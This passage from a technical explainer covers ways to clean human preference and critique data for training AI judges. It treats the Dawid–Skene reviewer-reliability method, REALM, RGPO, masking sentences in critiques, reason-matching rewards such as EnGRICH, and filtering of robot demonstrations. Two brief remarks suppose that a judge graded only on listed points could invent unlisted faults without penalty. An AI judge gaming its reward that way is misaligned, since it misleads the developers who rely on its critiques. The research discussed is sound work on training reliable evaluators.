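Labels become more accurate in both groups. But among the hard pairs, the filter deletes nearly half of the group, including two correct labels for every wrong one. The correct labels it deletes contradict the checker, so a judge trained on what remains will tend to repeat the checker's mistakes. If the reviewers and the checker tend to make mistakes on the same items, as the TRIVIA+ results suggest, the filter will also miss more of the wrong labels.

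Recent evidence on whether this matters in practice is mixed. Zhang and colleagues describe their non-robust pairs as "difficult or noisy" and don't try to separate the two, yet filtering out such pairs improved their reward models. It helped even on Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, where accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.9% to 86.2% with no labels flipped. Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that reward models learn almost nothing from pairs with gaps near zero also suggests that removing those pairs does little harm.

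However, results on UltraFeedback got steadily worse as Yeh and Li deleted more of the data, and a judge trained on the easiest tenth of Anthropic-HH overfitted. Most of these results are averages over whole test sets, so they could hide a decline on hard items. The gain from the curated dataset could also come as much from showing the easy pairs first as from leaving any out.

Variation between models or between training passes can partly distinguish mislabeled pairs from hard or ambiguous ones. When ten models disagree about a pair, it is probably hard or ambiguous, but the label is more likely to be a mistake if all ten rank the pair against it. However, ten models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, especially one that looks convincing.

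The more reliable test is to have people recheck a random sample of the flagged judgments, with enough time to look up facts and the option of marking both answers as bad. A sample of 400 would estimate the share of real errors to within about 5 percentage points. If most of the flagged judgments turn out to be correct, the developer should keep them. If most are plain mistakes, reversing them is better than deleting them because it preserves the data. If most of the pairs contain two bad answers to a bad question, deleting them is better.

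## Estimating how reliable each reviewer is

The filters described so far treat each judgment separately. But if the reviewer in the dates example often miscounts, all of that person's verdicts on arithmetic deserve less trust, including those no filter would flag. To account for a reviewer's reliability, a developer needs to know who made each judgment, which many published datasets omit. The developer must also work out which reviewers make mistakes, without having the right answers to check against.

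### The Dawid–Skene method

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to combine patient histories taken by several doctors when nobody knew the true answers. The difficulty is circular, since finding the truth requires the doctors' error rates and finding the error rates requires the truth. The method starts with a rough guess and alternates between the two:

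1. Guess the true label of every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each reviewer's error rates, such as how often this person calls a good answer bad and a bad answer good. Also estimate how common each true label is.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing. Uncertain items now count fractionally. If an answer is 80% likely to be good, a reviewer who called it bad has made 0.8 of an error.

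The calculation in step 3 is

P(true label is t) ∝ π_t × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

Here π_t is the share of items whose true label is t, and C₁(t, y₁) is the probability that reviewer 1 records the label y₁ when the true label is t. Statisticians call this alternation expectation–maximisation, or EM. Each round's estimates make the recorded labels at least as probable as before, though the process can settle on a solution that isn't the best overall.

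Suppose three reviewers compare answers A and B. Ruth is right 90% of the time, and Tom and Sam are each right 60% of the time. Ruth picks A, while Tom and Sam pick B. If either answer is equally likely to be better beforehand, the two possibilities compare as follows:

- A is better: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072
- B is better: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The probability that A is better is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018), or 80%, although the majority chose B. A weighted vote gives the same result if a reviewer with accuracy a has a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)). Ruth's weight is 2.20 and Tom's is 0.41, so it would take six reviewers like Tom to outvote her.

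The method uses separate error rates for each true label because people can be wrong in different ways. As Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) explain in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, a reviewer who answers "good" 90% of the time regardless of the item has no effect on the result. A reviewer who misread the scale and always gives the opposite of the right answer is as informative as a perfect one, if few others do the same.

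### Why three reviewers are enough

The error rates come from patterns of agreement. If two reviewers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ make independent mistakes on a two-way choice, they agree with probability

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Ruth therefore agrees with each of Tom and Sam 58% of the time, while Tom and Sam agree with each other 52% of the time. Working backwards from these three rates gives accuracies of 0.9 for Ruth and 0.6 for both Tom and Sam. With only Ruth and Tom, there would be one agreement rate and two unknown accuracies. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for three observers for this reason, using an example in which three radiologists assessed the same patients.

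Accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates, so we have to assume that reviewers generally do better than chance. The method also needs a lot of data when they do only slightly better. Even after 10,000 shared items, Tom and Sam's measured agreement could be a point too high or too low. If it were 53%, Ruth's estimated accuracy would be 83%, and if it were 51%, the estimate would be an impossible 107%. A larger pool of reviewers helps because it lets us compare Ruth with more people.

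Passonneau and Carpenter tried the method on word meanings, with up to 25 crowdworkers labelling each use of a word. The crowdsourced labels cost less than half as much as labels from trained annotators. The method gave most of them a high probability of being correct, even for words on which the trained annotators had often disagreed. However, these probabilities assume that people's mistakes are independent.

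### Known answers and repeated items

A developer can also test reviewers directly by mixing in *gold items*, which already have a reliable answer. The dates pair would make a good one, because the instructions settle how to count. Gold items can expose a mistake that all the reviewers make, which comparing reviewers with each other can't do.

The drawback is that getting true answers for enough items can be difficult and expensive, so researchers commonly collect several labels per item instead (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017). A reviewer who gets 16 of 20 gold items right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the range is still about 72% to 88%. (Passonneau and Carpenter give 74% to 86%, which is too narrow.) Gold items also need clear answers, so a reviewer who does well on them may not do as well on close comparisons.

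Repeated items don't need a known answer. If their mistakes were random, Ruth would give the same verdict twice on 82% of repeated pairs and Tom on 52%. But a reviewer who always chose the longer answer would give the same verdict twice on 100% of them, so repeated items work best alongside gold ones. A reviewer who is consistent but often wrong on gold items has probably misunderstood the instructions, which the developer can explain again. A reviewer who is often wrong and also inconsistent is more likely to be guessing.

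### Dismissing reviewers or weighting them

After estimating Tom's and Sam's accuracy, a developer could stop using their judgments. In the example, this would never change the verdict, because their combined weight is less than Ruth's. But it would discard information about confidence that a judge trained on soft labels could use. Ruth's answer is 95% likely to be right when Tom and Sam both agree with her, 90% when they split, and 80% when both oppose her.

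Weaker reviewers matter more when they are closer in ability to the best reviewer. If one reviewer is right 80% of the time and two others 70%, a majority vote among the three is right about 83% of the time, slightly more often than the best reviewer alone. Dismissing reviewers makes most sense when they are plainly guessing, because their judgments should get no weight and the developer is still paying them.

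Filtering out unreliable reviewers risks removing the wrong people. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested filters for unreliable annotators on subjective tasks and found that they often removed people who disagreed with the rest instead of spammers. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best. By comparison, Ghafouri and colleagues removed half of the reviewers in their PluriHarms test.

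For comparisons, a reward model can include the weight in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(reviewer j prefers A to B) = σ(β_j × (r_A − r_B))

The number β_j measures how closely reviewer j's choices follow the scores. With a score difference of 2, a reviewer with β = 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.25 picks it 62% of the time. A reviewer with β = 0 is guessing, and one with a negative β tends to pick the worse answer. Doubling all the scores and halving every β doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so training has to fix the scale of one or the other.

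Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, developed an EM method that learns the scores and the reviewers' reliability together under this kind of model. They report that it withstands both spammers and reviewers who deliberately give wrong answers. *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model with the same two parts.

The formula describes reviewers who miss small differences better than it describes reviewers who sometimes stop reading. When the score difference is 8, it predicts that a reviewer with β = 0.25 is right 88% of the time, and that this accuracy rises as the difference grows. But a person who answers a fifth of the questions at random would still get about 10% wrong, however large the difference.

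### Reliability scores on MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid–Skene method to two preference datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with four verdicts each, made by 227 people, some of them domain experts. The HelpSteer2 data have 11,824 pairs with up to six verdicts each. The researchers used only the verdicts on helpfulness and allowed three labels: A, B or a tie.

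Each reviewer's reliability score is the average of three rates: how often they recognise that A is better, that B is better, and that the two are tied. A random guesser scores about 0.33. The mean on MultiPref was 0.646, and most scores lay between 0.5 and 0.8. These scores are hard to interpret as accuracy because ties count for a third of the total. Someone who judged every unequal pair correctly but never called a tie would score 0.67.

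Some MultiPref reviewers scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues attributed this mainly to reviewers having labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. A developer who dismissed everyone below 0.4 would therefore mostly dismiss people who had labelled few comparisons, not people shown to be unreliable.

On HelpSteer2 the scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, but they don't describe individual people. The dataset doesn't identify reviewers, so the researchers treated all the verdicts listed first as one "annotator", all those listed second as another, and so on. The positions differed systematically. For example, verdicts in the first three positions had higher average scores, and those in the last had the smallest differences between answers. This could reflect how the file was assembled as much as who did the reviewing.

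The researchers then used the scores to train language models with a method they call Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). It replaces the majority vote used in ordinary training with the Dawid–Skene estimates, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable reviewers agree. The weighting is mild, since under the published formula a pair with an even split still gets 57% of the weight of a unanimous one.

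The researchers added RGPO to three training methods on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On benchmarks where an AI judge compares the trained model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, 32 of 36 results improved, 15 of them significantly. The table breaks down the gain for Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref with DPO, showing how often the judge preferred the model's answers, as a percentage.

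| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Equal votes, without the least confident verdicts | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Equal votes, with RGPO's weights | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Dawid–Skene labels, without the weights | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain came from the new labels. But they also raised the share of MultiPref pairs classed as ties from 12% to 29%, and training leaves out ties. The improvement may therefore come from dropping close pairs as much as from knowing which reviewers to trust.

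The comparison with confidence filtering doesn't settle this, because that filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 individual verdicts. A better control would drop as many pairs as RGPO did, choosing those with the closest votes and treating all reviewers as equally reliable. Training time reportedly fell by about 19%, as one would expect with 19% fewer pairs. None of these tests measured a judge's accuracy.

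### REALM: one label per item

Dawid–Skene needs several people to label the same items, but most preference datasets have one verdict per pair. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each reviewer's labels with the predictions of the model being trained. The model learns from everyone's labels on similar items, so a reviewer whose labels often match its predictions gains influence over the training.

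With K possible labels, the method assumes that

P(reviewer i records y) = β_i × p(y) + (1 − β_i) / K

Here p(y) is the model's probability for label y, and β_i, between 0 and 1, is the reviewer's estimated expertise. Training adjusts β_i together with the model. For a choice between A and B, this is forward correction with a flip rate of (1 − β_i)/2 for all of the reviewer's labels.

If the model gives the recorded answer only a 10% chance, a label from a reviewer with β = 0.9 pushes the model towards that answer at 64% of the usual strength, while one from a reviewer with β = 0.2 pushes it at only 5%. This format suits a generative judge that answers A or B, but not a critic that writes free text.

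The researchers tested REALM on four datasets where crowdworkers had labelled short texts, for instance as personal attacks or positive film reviews. For each dataset, they combined labels from the workers who agreed most with a set of trusted labels and from those who agreed least. The table shows the percentage of test items that a 250-million-parameter model labelled correctly.

| Dataset | One label: ordinary training | One label: REALM | All labels: ordinary training | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid–Skene | All labels: REALM |
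|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| WikiToxicity | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| SentPolarity | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| GoEmotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

REALM was best on the first three datasets with either amount of data, and also with a larger model. It led the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points. REALM made almost no difference on GoEmotions, where trained raters of similar quality had labelled the data. The researchers built the other pools from the best and worst workers, so the gains would probably be smaller in an ordinary pool.

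REALM also beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 tests with simulated reviewers, by 5 points on average. In the hardest of these, one reviewer was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. Those two were considerably worse than random, since guessing among four options gives 25%, though the paper calls them "near-random".

This explains why Dawid–Skene failed in the same setting. When all three reviewers labelled every item in OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, training on Dawid–Skene labels gave 19.4% accuracy, compared with 44.9% for the raw labels and 56.6% for REALM. The two bad reviewers agreed with each other on about 28% of questions and with the good one on only 12%, so they looked more reliable. If the bad reviewers had guessed at random, every pair of reviewers would have agreed 25% of the time, and agreement rates could not have been used to identify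 the good one.

Dawid–Skene did better with a more even spread of accuracies (90%, 50% and 10%). It beat REALM on four of five datasets after short training, but REALM overtook it on four of five after ten times as many steps.

REALM does poorly on two-way choices, the usual format for training judges. On PIQA, which has two options per question, it estimated the good reviewer's expertise (β) at only 0.28 in the hardest test. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to a β of 0.8. Part of the reason is that reviewers who are usually wrong all choose the same wrong answer when there are only two options, whereas their wrong answers are scattered when there are four.

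A model of 780 million parameters trained on the raw PIQA labels scored 26%, so it had learned to usually give the opposite of the right answer. REALM scored 76%. The labels alone can't explain REALM's score, because the reversed answers fit two of the three reviewers. Presumably the model could already answer many of the questions correctly, and REALM reduced the influence of reviewers who disagreed with those answers. A smaller model's score fell from about 66% to 41% when the researchers let the expertise estimates change only slowly, which supports this explanation. If it is right, REALM can also underrate a reviewer who corrects one of the model's existing mistakes.

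### When the estimates mislead

A simple way to partly compensate for having too few labels is to pull uncertain scores towards the average. Suppose the average accuracy is 65% and the developer adds 20 imaginary judgments, 13 of them correct, to each reviewer's record. A reviewer with 2 correct verdicts out of 5 moves from 40% to 60%, while one with 200 out of 500 moves only to 41%. The right number of imaginary judgments depends on how much reviewers' true accuracy varies.

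Reliability also varies by subject. A reviewer might be right 95% of the time on cooking and 55% on arithmetic. If they judged equal numbers of items in each, their overall accuracy would be 75%, and their vote on the dates example would get a weight of 1.10 instead of the 0.20 that matches their accuracy on arithmetic. One version of REALM learns a separate score for each subject, and it beat ordinary training in all 27 tests of overall accuracy with three question sets. But someone must sort the items by subject, and each score is based on less data. MultiPref has about 184 verdicts per reviewer, which would leave about 18 for each of ten subjects.

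Item difficulty causes a similar distortion. Huang and colleagues' method has no term for how hard an item is, so a reviewer who happens to get mostly close pairs will tend to look worse than an equally careful colleague with easy ones. This contradicts their claim that the scores don't unfairly penalise people who labelled many ambiguous comparisons.

Copying does more damage because it looks like reliability. Suppose Sam stops reading and copies Tom. They now agree 100% of the time, and Ruth still agrees with each of them 58% of the time. The same calculation that found Ruth's accuracy before now puts Tom and Sam at 100% and Ruth at 58%. This would also happen if two reviewers pasted in verdicts from the same chatbot or were misled by the same features of an answer. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a milder case, in which annotators marking names in text tended to overlook the same difficult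 ones. Gold items can reveal these shared errors if they include the kinds of items that reviewers get wrong together.

The hardest case is a lone dissenter who is right. In the worked example, Ruth overruled two colleagues only because she had earned a good record by agreeing with others on other items. Suppose instead that a pharmacist and four other reviewers all have an estimated accuracy of 70%, and only the pharmacist notices that an answer recommends a dangerous dose. The method gives the other four a 93% chance of being right and counts 0.93 of an error against the pharmacist. If this happens often, the pharmacist's estimated accuracy falls, and the method gives less weight to the pharmacist's next correct objection. To prevent this, the developer could include gold items on medicines or ask a second pharmacist to check the disputed answers.

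## Selecting the usable parts of a written critique or demonstration

A reviewer whose verdicts are usually right can still write sentences that an AI judge shouldn't copy. Of the four sentences in the dates critique, one is false and one is about a phone. Giving the reviewer more or less weight would affect all four sentences equally, so the developer has to choose which parts of the response to use.

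### Imitating some aspects of a person and not others

A system that learns to imitate a person is normally trained to match everything the person does. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (2016), Jessica Taylor argued that this is inefficient when some aspects matter more than others, and suggested changing the scoring rule, the formula that grades the imitation during training.

Her first suggestion was *moment matching*, where moments are averages of chosen features. Suppose a person answers each question with a number. A model learns to predict a bell curve that makes the person's actual numbers likely, and the system answers by drawing a number from that curve. It copies only the person's average and spread. If half of the reviewers score an answer 2 and the other half score it 6, the curve has an average of 4, so the system will most often give scores near 4, which no reviewer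 gave. A more elaborate version infers a goal from a person's actions, then acts like someone who pursues that goal imperfectly.

Taylor's second suggestion was to combine *proper scoring rules*. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its real probabilities. The log loss used to train reward models is an example. If reviewers choose answer A 70% of the time, a judge gets the best average score by giving A a 70% chance. The sum of two proper rules is also proper, because the honest forecast is best under both. A developer could score a judge partly on how well it predicts reviewers' exact words and partly on how well it matches a chosen feature of their reviews, such as how often they point out factual errors.

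However, the weights only set priorities. A judge with enough data and capacity would still score best by copying the reviewers exactly, mistakes included, and the weights matter only when it can't match everything. To exclude something, developers have to stop scoring the judge on it.

Taylor was unsure how safe this is, since a system may act dangerously wherever it doesn't do the task as a person would. She suggested looking for realistic cases where that happens. For a judge, the obvious risk is that any behavior not graded in training can change in unintended ways. For example, a judge graded only on whether it names the right faults could also invent others without penalty.

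### Masking sentences in the loss

A model can learn to write critiques by predicting human ones a token at a time. *MMC* (2025), which trains a critic for answers about images, uses the standard loss, where every token of the critique counts. The masked version lets the developer choose which tokens count:

L = −Σ m_t log p(y_t | x, y_before t)

Here x is the question with its two answers, y_t is the token at position t in the critique, and p is the judge's probability for that token given everything before it. The mask, m_t, is 1 if training should count the token and 0 if it should ignore it. Values in between give the token partial weight.

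The table applies this to the dates critique, for a judge that should measure overall quality. The losses are invented for illustration.

| Sentence | Loss | Mask | Masked loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B is better laid out." | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| "A shows no working." | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| "44 is right." | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "The table was hard to read on my phone." | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | | 13 |

The remark about the phone is long and hard to predict, so without a mask it accounts for more than half of the loss. Much of the training would then go toward predicting when reviewers mention phones. If the recorded verdict, B, was based on the wrong count, it also needs to be masked or corrected.

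Tokens that are easy to predict can also distort training. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to edit answers using human feedback and found that it often copied the original answer. They suspect this happened because human edits leave most of the opening text unchanged, so copying predicts most tokens well. To counter this, they trained the model on pairs in which a good edit is preferred to an unedited copy. Masking the unchanged tokens might also prevent the copying.

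Masking a false sentence, such as "44 is right", keeps the judge from being trained on it but doesn't teach the judge that it is false. A judge that already miscounts will go on miscounting. To change that, the developer needs to train it on the correct sentence, "45 is right".

### Why masking a sentence differs from deleting it

The judge still reads a masked sentence as context for later ones. Suppose the reviewer had written "44 is right, so B wins", and the developer masked only the first three words. The judge wouldn't learn to write "44 is right", but it would learn to write "so B wins" after reading it. Deleting them would be no better, because "so B wins" would then follow "A shows no working", which doesn't support it. When a sentence depends on a false one, the developer should mask or delete both.

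Masking works better than deletion when reviewers correct themselves. Suppose a reviewer writes, "I get 44. But the instructions count 3 March to 4 March as one day, so it's 45." If the developer masks only the first sentence, the judge can learn to correct a wrong count without learning to produce one. Deleting that sentence would remove the error that the second sentence corrects.

The closest experiments come from other kinds of training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models from scratch and tried to have them learn biology but not medicine from the text. One method masked the medical tokens, so the model read them but wasn't trained to predict them. The other also replaced them with a placeholder. Masking alone keeps the text coherent, but the model can still learn something about medicine from the tokens it reads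 as context.

When they replaced medical tokens with placeholders, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they discarded whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. Replacing tokens also harmed the models' grasp of biology less than discarding documents did. This supports selecting parts of a text over discarding all of it, though medical terms are probably easier to recognise than false sentences in a critique.

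A developer can also leave a masked sentence in place but stop the model from using it as context, by blocking its attention to those tokens. *Surprise Masking* (2026) compares masking with and without this block as a way to keep private data out of fine-tuned models. The results were similar, although the version with the block appears to have had only one run. Discarding every record that contained a selected token left just 293 records.

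### Checking each point

The most dependable way to set the mask is to check each claim against a source or with a tool. The developer can check "44 is right" with a calendar, test whether a program works by running it, and check many factual claims against a reference text. "B is better laid out" can't be checked this way. A true claim can also be irrelevant, as the remark about the phone presumably is, so the developer has to judge separately whether each point bears on quality.

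Another option is to ask a second reviewer, or the original one, to check each point. After seeing the counting instructions, the reviewer who wrote the dates critique would probably withdraw "44 is right" and keep "A shows no working". VariErr, a dataset covered in a later section, uses this kind of check. But the extra check takes more of people's time, and a second reviewer who trusts the same neat table will approve the same mistake.

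HelpSteer3 selects written feedback by how closely reviewers' verdicts agree. More than 7,000 people reviewed chatbot answers in two to ten sentences, starting with a verdict from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Each answer had three to five reviewers. Wang and colleagues kept the three reviews of each answer whose verdicts agreed most, because early inspection suggested that outliers tended to be mistaken. They also dropped prompts where even these three verdicts were far apart.

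This filter keeps or discards whole critiques based on their verdicts. It keeps a false sentence if the reviewer's overall verdict is typical, and discards an accurate critique if its author was the only one to notice a serious fault.

For the data used to train the editing model, the team also checked whether anyone had acted on the feedback. A separate group of people edited the answers and summarised their changes, and a language model dropped any feedback that the summary didn't address. An edit is only limited evidence that the feedback was right, because the editors' job was to follow it. An obedient editor would have followed mistaken feedback and changed a correct 45 to 44. Early in the project, though, editors often ignored the feedback in favour of their own opinions.

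### Keeping only reasons that lead to the recorded verdict

Developers can filter critiques without extra human work by having a model write several critiques of each pair and keeping those whose verdict matches the recorded label. Reinforcement learning on labels similarly rewards the critiques that match.

This removes critiques that reach the wrong verdict when the label is right, but it removes the good ones when the label is wrong. For the first-week record, where the reviewer chose B, it would delete a critique with the correct count of 45 days and keep a well-argued one for 44.

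Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, the model is right about 80% of pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers'. The model's verdict then matches the label in 68% of critiques, with both right in 64% and both wrong in 4%. If only the matching critiques are kept, about 6% of them have wrong labels, down from 20%. However, each critique in this 6% argues for the wrong answer convincingly enough that the model accepted it. If neat tables mislead both the model and the reviewers, the share will be higher.

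The filter also keeps the flawed reasons that often lie behind right verdicts.

For problems with a known answer, a developer can test whether a critique helps a model fix its mistake. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one by Saunders and colleagues from 2022, which found that models can often correct their code and summaries when the feedback is good. *MMC* has a model use each critique to revise the wrong answer ten times, then filters the critiques by how many revisions are correct.

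A vague critique can pass this test, because "Please check this again" might be enough to make the model change 44 to 45. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore also checks each critique against a rubric and keeps only those that pass both checks. Another safeguard would be to measure how often the model succeeds when it revises its answer without a critique.

### Matching the points in human critiques

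Several recent methods use human critiques as lists of points for a judge to find, instead of text for it to copy. One of them, Wang and colleagues' RM-NLHF, adds a bonus when a judge's critique matches the reviewer's. To choose a way of measuring the match, the team labeled 49 AI-written critiques as correct or incorrect by hand, then tested how often language models agreed with those labels. The models either assessed each critique directly or compared its points with those in the human critique. One version of the comparison used only the core arguments, not minor remarks.

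| Checker | Direct assessment | Comparison with all human points | Comparison with core points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 42 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 38 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 37 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

Having a human critique for comparison helped every checker. Leaving out the minor remarks seemed to help the two stronger checkers a little, but the difference was only three or four critiques and could easily be due to chance.

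When the team removed the bonus, the average accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter judge on seven benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 61.6%. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but this doesn't match the seven scores in its table.) When the team used the bonus only for pairs that had human critiques and rewarded verdicts alone for the rest, the judge did worse than with no bonus. The team therefore trained another model to predict the bonus for pairs without critiques.

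*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to split each human critique in HelpSteer3 into separate reasons and to drop generic statements and repetition. The researchers keep only items with three to seven reasons, because they found that very short or long lists often came from poor feedback. They read 93 of the resulting lists and judged them faithful to the original critiques.

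In one of their examples, a user asks for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human critique makes four points, including that one answer breaks the limit and never names the product. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, both 2025 models, chose the same answer as the human, but o3 made three of the four points and o3-mini made none. o3-mini praised the winner's emojis and its heading, which claimed that the advertisements were under 100 characters, but didn't count the characters.

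Their training method multiplies two scores:

reward = verdict score × reason score

The verdict score is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The reason score is higher when the judge finds more of the human's reasons and lists them before its other points. If the human gave two reasons and the judge lists them first and third, the reason score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If they come second and third, it is 0.58. A correct verdict with no matching reason gets no reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that this method beat training on verdicts alone by 3 percentage points on the benchmark RM-Bench and by 7 on JudgeBench.

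But this filter picks out reasons that are specific, and a specific reason may be false or irrelevant. The dates critique makes four points, so it would pass the length rule. "44 is right" and the complaint about the phone are both specific, so they could end up on the list.

### EnGRICH and its ablations

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques to train a model that lists the points a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second model checks the judge's critique against this list and counts the points it matches (m), misses (u) and gets wrong (e). The score is

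2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a critique matches three of five points, it scores 0.75 when it leaves out the other two and 0.60 when it misstates them. As in RM-NLHF, the judge earns a bonus from this score only if its verdict matches the label. However, selective grading risks drift because points outside the list don't affect the score, so the judge can add an invented complaint without penalty.

The study compares ways to use human critiques. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on seven benchmarks for judges built on two base models.

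| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating whole human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Rewarding right verdicts with matching reasons | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Rewarding right verdicts only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitating whole critiques made the smaller judge worse than it was before training. The method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, in the third row, produced a better judge from the same 12,000 pairs. Some of that improvement probably comes from using reinforcement learning instead of imitation, since rewarding verdicts alone also worked well, though with five times as many pairs. RM-NLHF did slightly better than rewarding verdicts alone on one base model and no better on the other.

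EnGRICH has a clearer lead, but the points from human critiques alone don't explain it. Li and colleagues also tried training the model that lists the points on the human critiques and then freezing it. With Gemma3-12B, this lowered the average to 66.7%, slightly below training on verdicts alone. In the full method, this model keeps learning during the judge's training. For the 48,000 pairs without a human critique, it gets a higher reward when its points favour critiques that reach the recorded verdict, so a wrong label can teach it to list points that support the wrong answer.

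Another part of the method has a similar weakness. When all of the judge's attempts at a pair contradict the label, the judge revises one of them using hints from the list, which don't reveal the label. If the revised verdict matches the label, the new critique replaces the old one. This step raised the average by about 1 point. But when every attempt contradicts a label, the label may well be wrong. For example, if every attempt counted 45 days and the label implied 44, a revised critique would be kept only if its verdict fit the count of 44.

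The score improved the judge's reasons. When the researchers removed it but kept the hints, the share of correct verdicts with unreliable reasons rose from 17% to 26%. They measured reliability by having GPT-5.5 assess how well the judge's reasons matched human critiques.

### Dropping segments of a demonstration

Researchers in robotics have tested selection within a demonstration more directly. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Extraneousness-Aware Imitation Learning*, consider videos that contain irrelevant stretches, such as a cook who stops to wipe off sweat while cutting potatoes. Their method compares several videos of the same task:

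1. A neural network turns each frame, with the action taken, into a vector. It learns to give similar vectors to frames from the same stage of the task in different videos.
2. Starting from the first frame of each video, the method finds the most similar frames in the other videos. The frames chosen most often are averaged to estimate the current stage of the task.
3. In each video, it picks the later frame that is closest to this average, then repeats the process from there. It drops the frames it skips.

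The researchers had added the irrelevant segments themselves, so they could measure how many the method removed. "Ordinary" in the table means imitation of the unfiltered videos.

| Task | Irrelevant frames before | Irrelevant frames after | Success, ordinary | Success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, simulated | 28.4% | 6.8% | 77% | 85% |
| Push, simulated | 25.1% | 2.8% | 66% | 79% |
| Stir, simulated | 30.6% | 3.6% | 55% | 83% |
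| Reach, real robot | 34.6% | 9.6% | 40% | 80% |
| Push, real robot | 39.4% | 4.1% | 10% | 75% |

Filtering helped on every task, although robots that learned from perfect simulated demonstrations succeeded every time. Comparing imperfect videos with each other also removed more irrelevant frames than matching them to a perfect one. (The published counts are puzzling, because in two of the simulated tasks they show more relevant frames after filtering than before.)

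Real mistakes are messier than added segments. *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations* (Sojib and Begum, 2024) collected 1,200 demonstrations from 15 people with no robotics experience. Some knocked things over or wandered off course before finishing the task, and others failed. It also added deliberate errors, mostly made by an expert, such as picking up a spoon and throwing it on the table.

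Their method drops whole recordings whose actions or paths are inconsistent with the rest. In tests where 20% of the recordings were failed attempts, it missed 5% to 35% of the failed attempts, depending on the task. Filtering raised the robot's success rate on all five tasks, for example from 71% to 90% at lifting a block and from 20% to 100% at moving a spoon.

Dropping a whole recording can waste good material, because a person may do everything right until the last second. A follow-up paper, *Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Ghattas and Begum, 2025), therefore adds a second stage that divides recordings into subtasks and marks the most unusual segments as bad.

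Another option is to repair the mistake. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey let a robot assume that the person meant an action close to the one they showed. If a novice demonstrating air hockey narrowly misses the puck, the robot may learn to hit it. The developer sets how far the robot can depart from the demonstration. A wider range gives simpler behaviour that may be further from what the person did. This method is harder to apply to a critique, because if the critic mistakenly writes 44, the possible corrections 43 and 45 are equally close.

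### What carries over to reviewing

A demonstration for a judge could be a reviewer's account of reading both answers, checking the instructions, counting the days and choosing one answer. Comparing several reviewers' accounts of the same pair would probably show that most counted the days and only one mentioned a phone. But the robot methods depend on assumptions that may not hold for reviews.

Zheng and colleagues assume that more than half of each video is relevant, but only two of the four sentences in the dates critique are usable. Their method also relies on the useful steps appearing in most videos and in the same order. Reviewers can make their points in any order, and the most valuable point may be one that only one reviewer makes, such as a pharmacist's warning about a dangerous dose.

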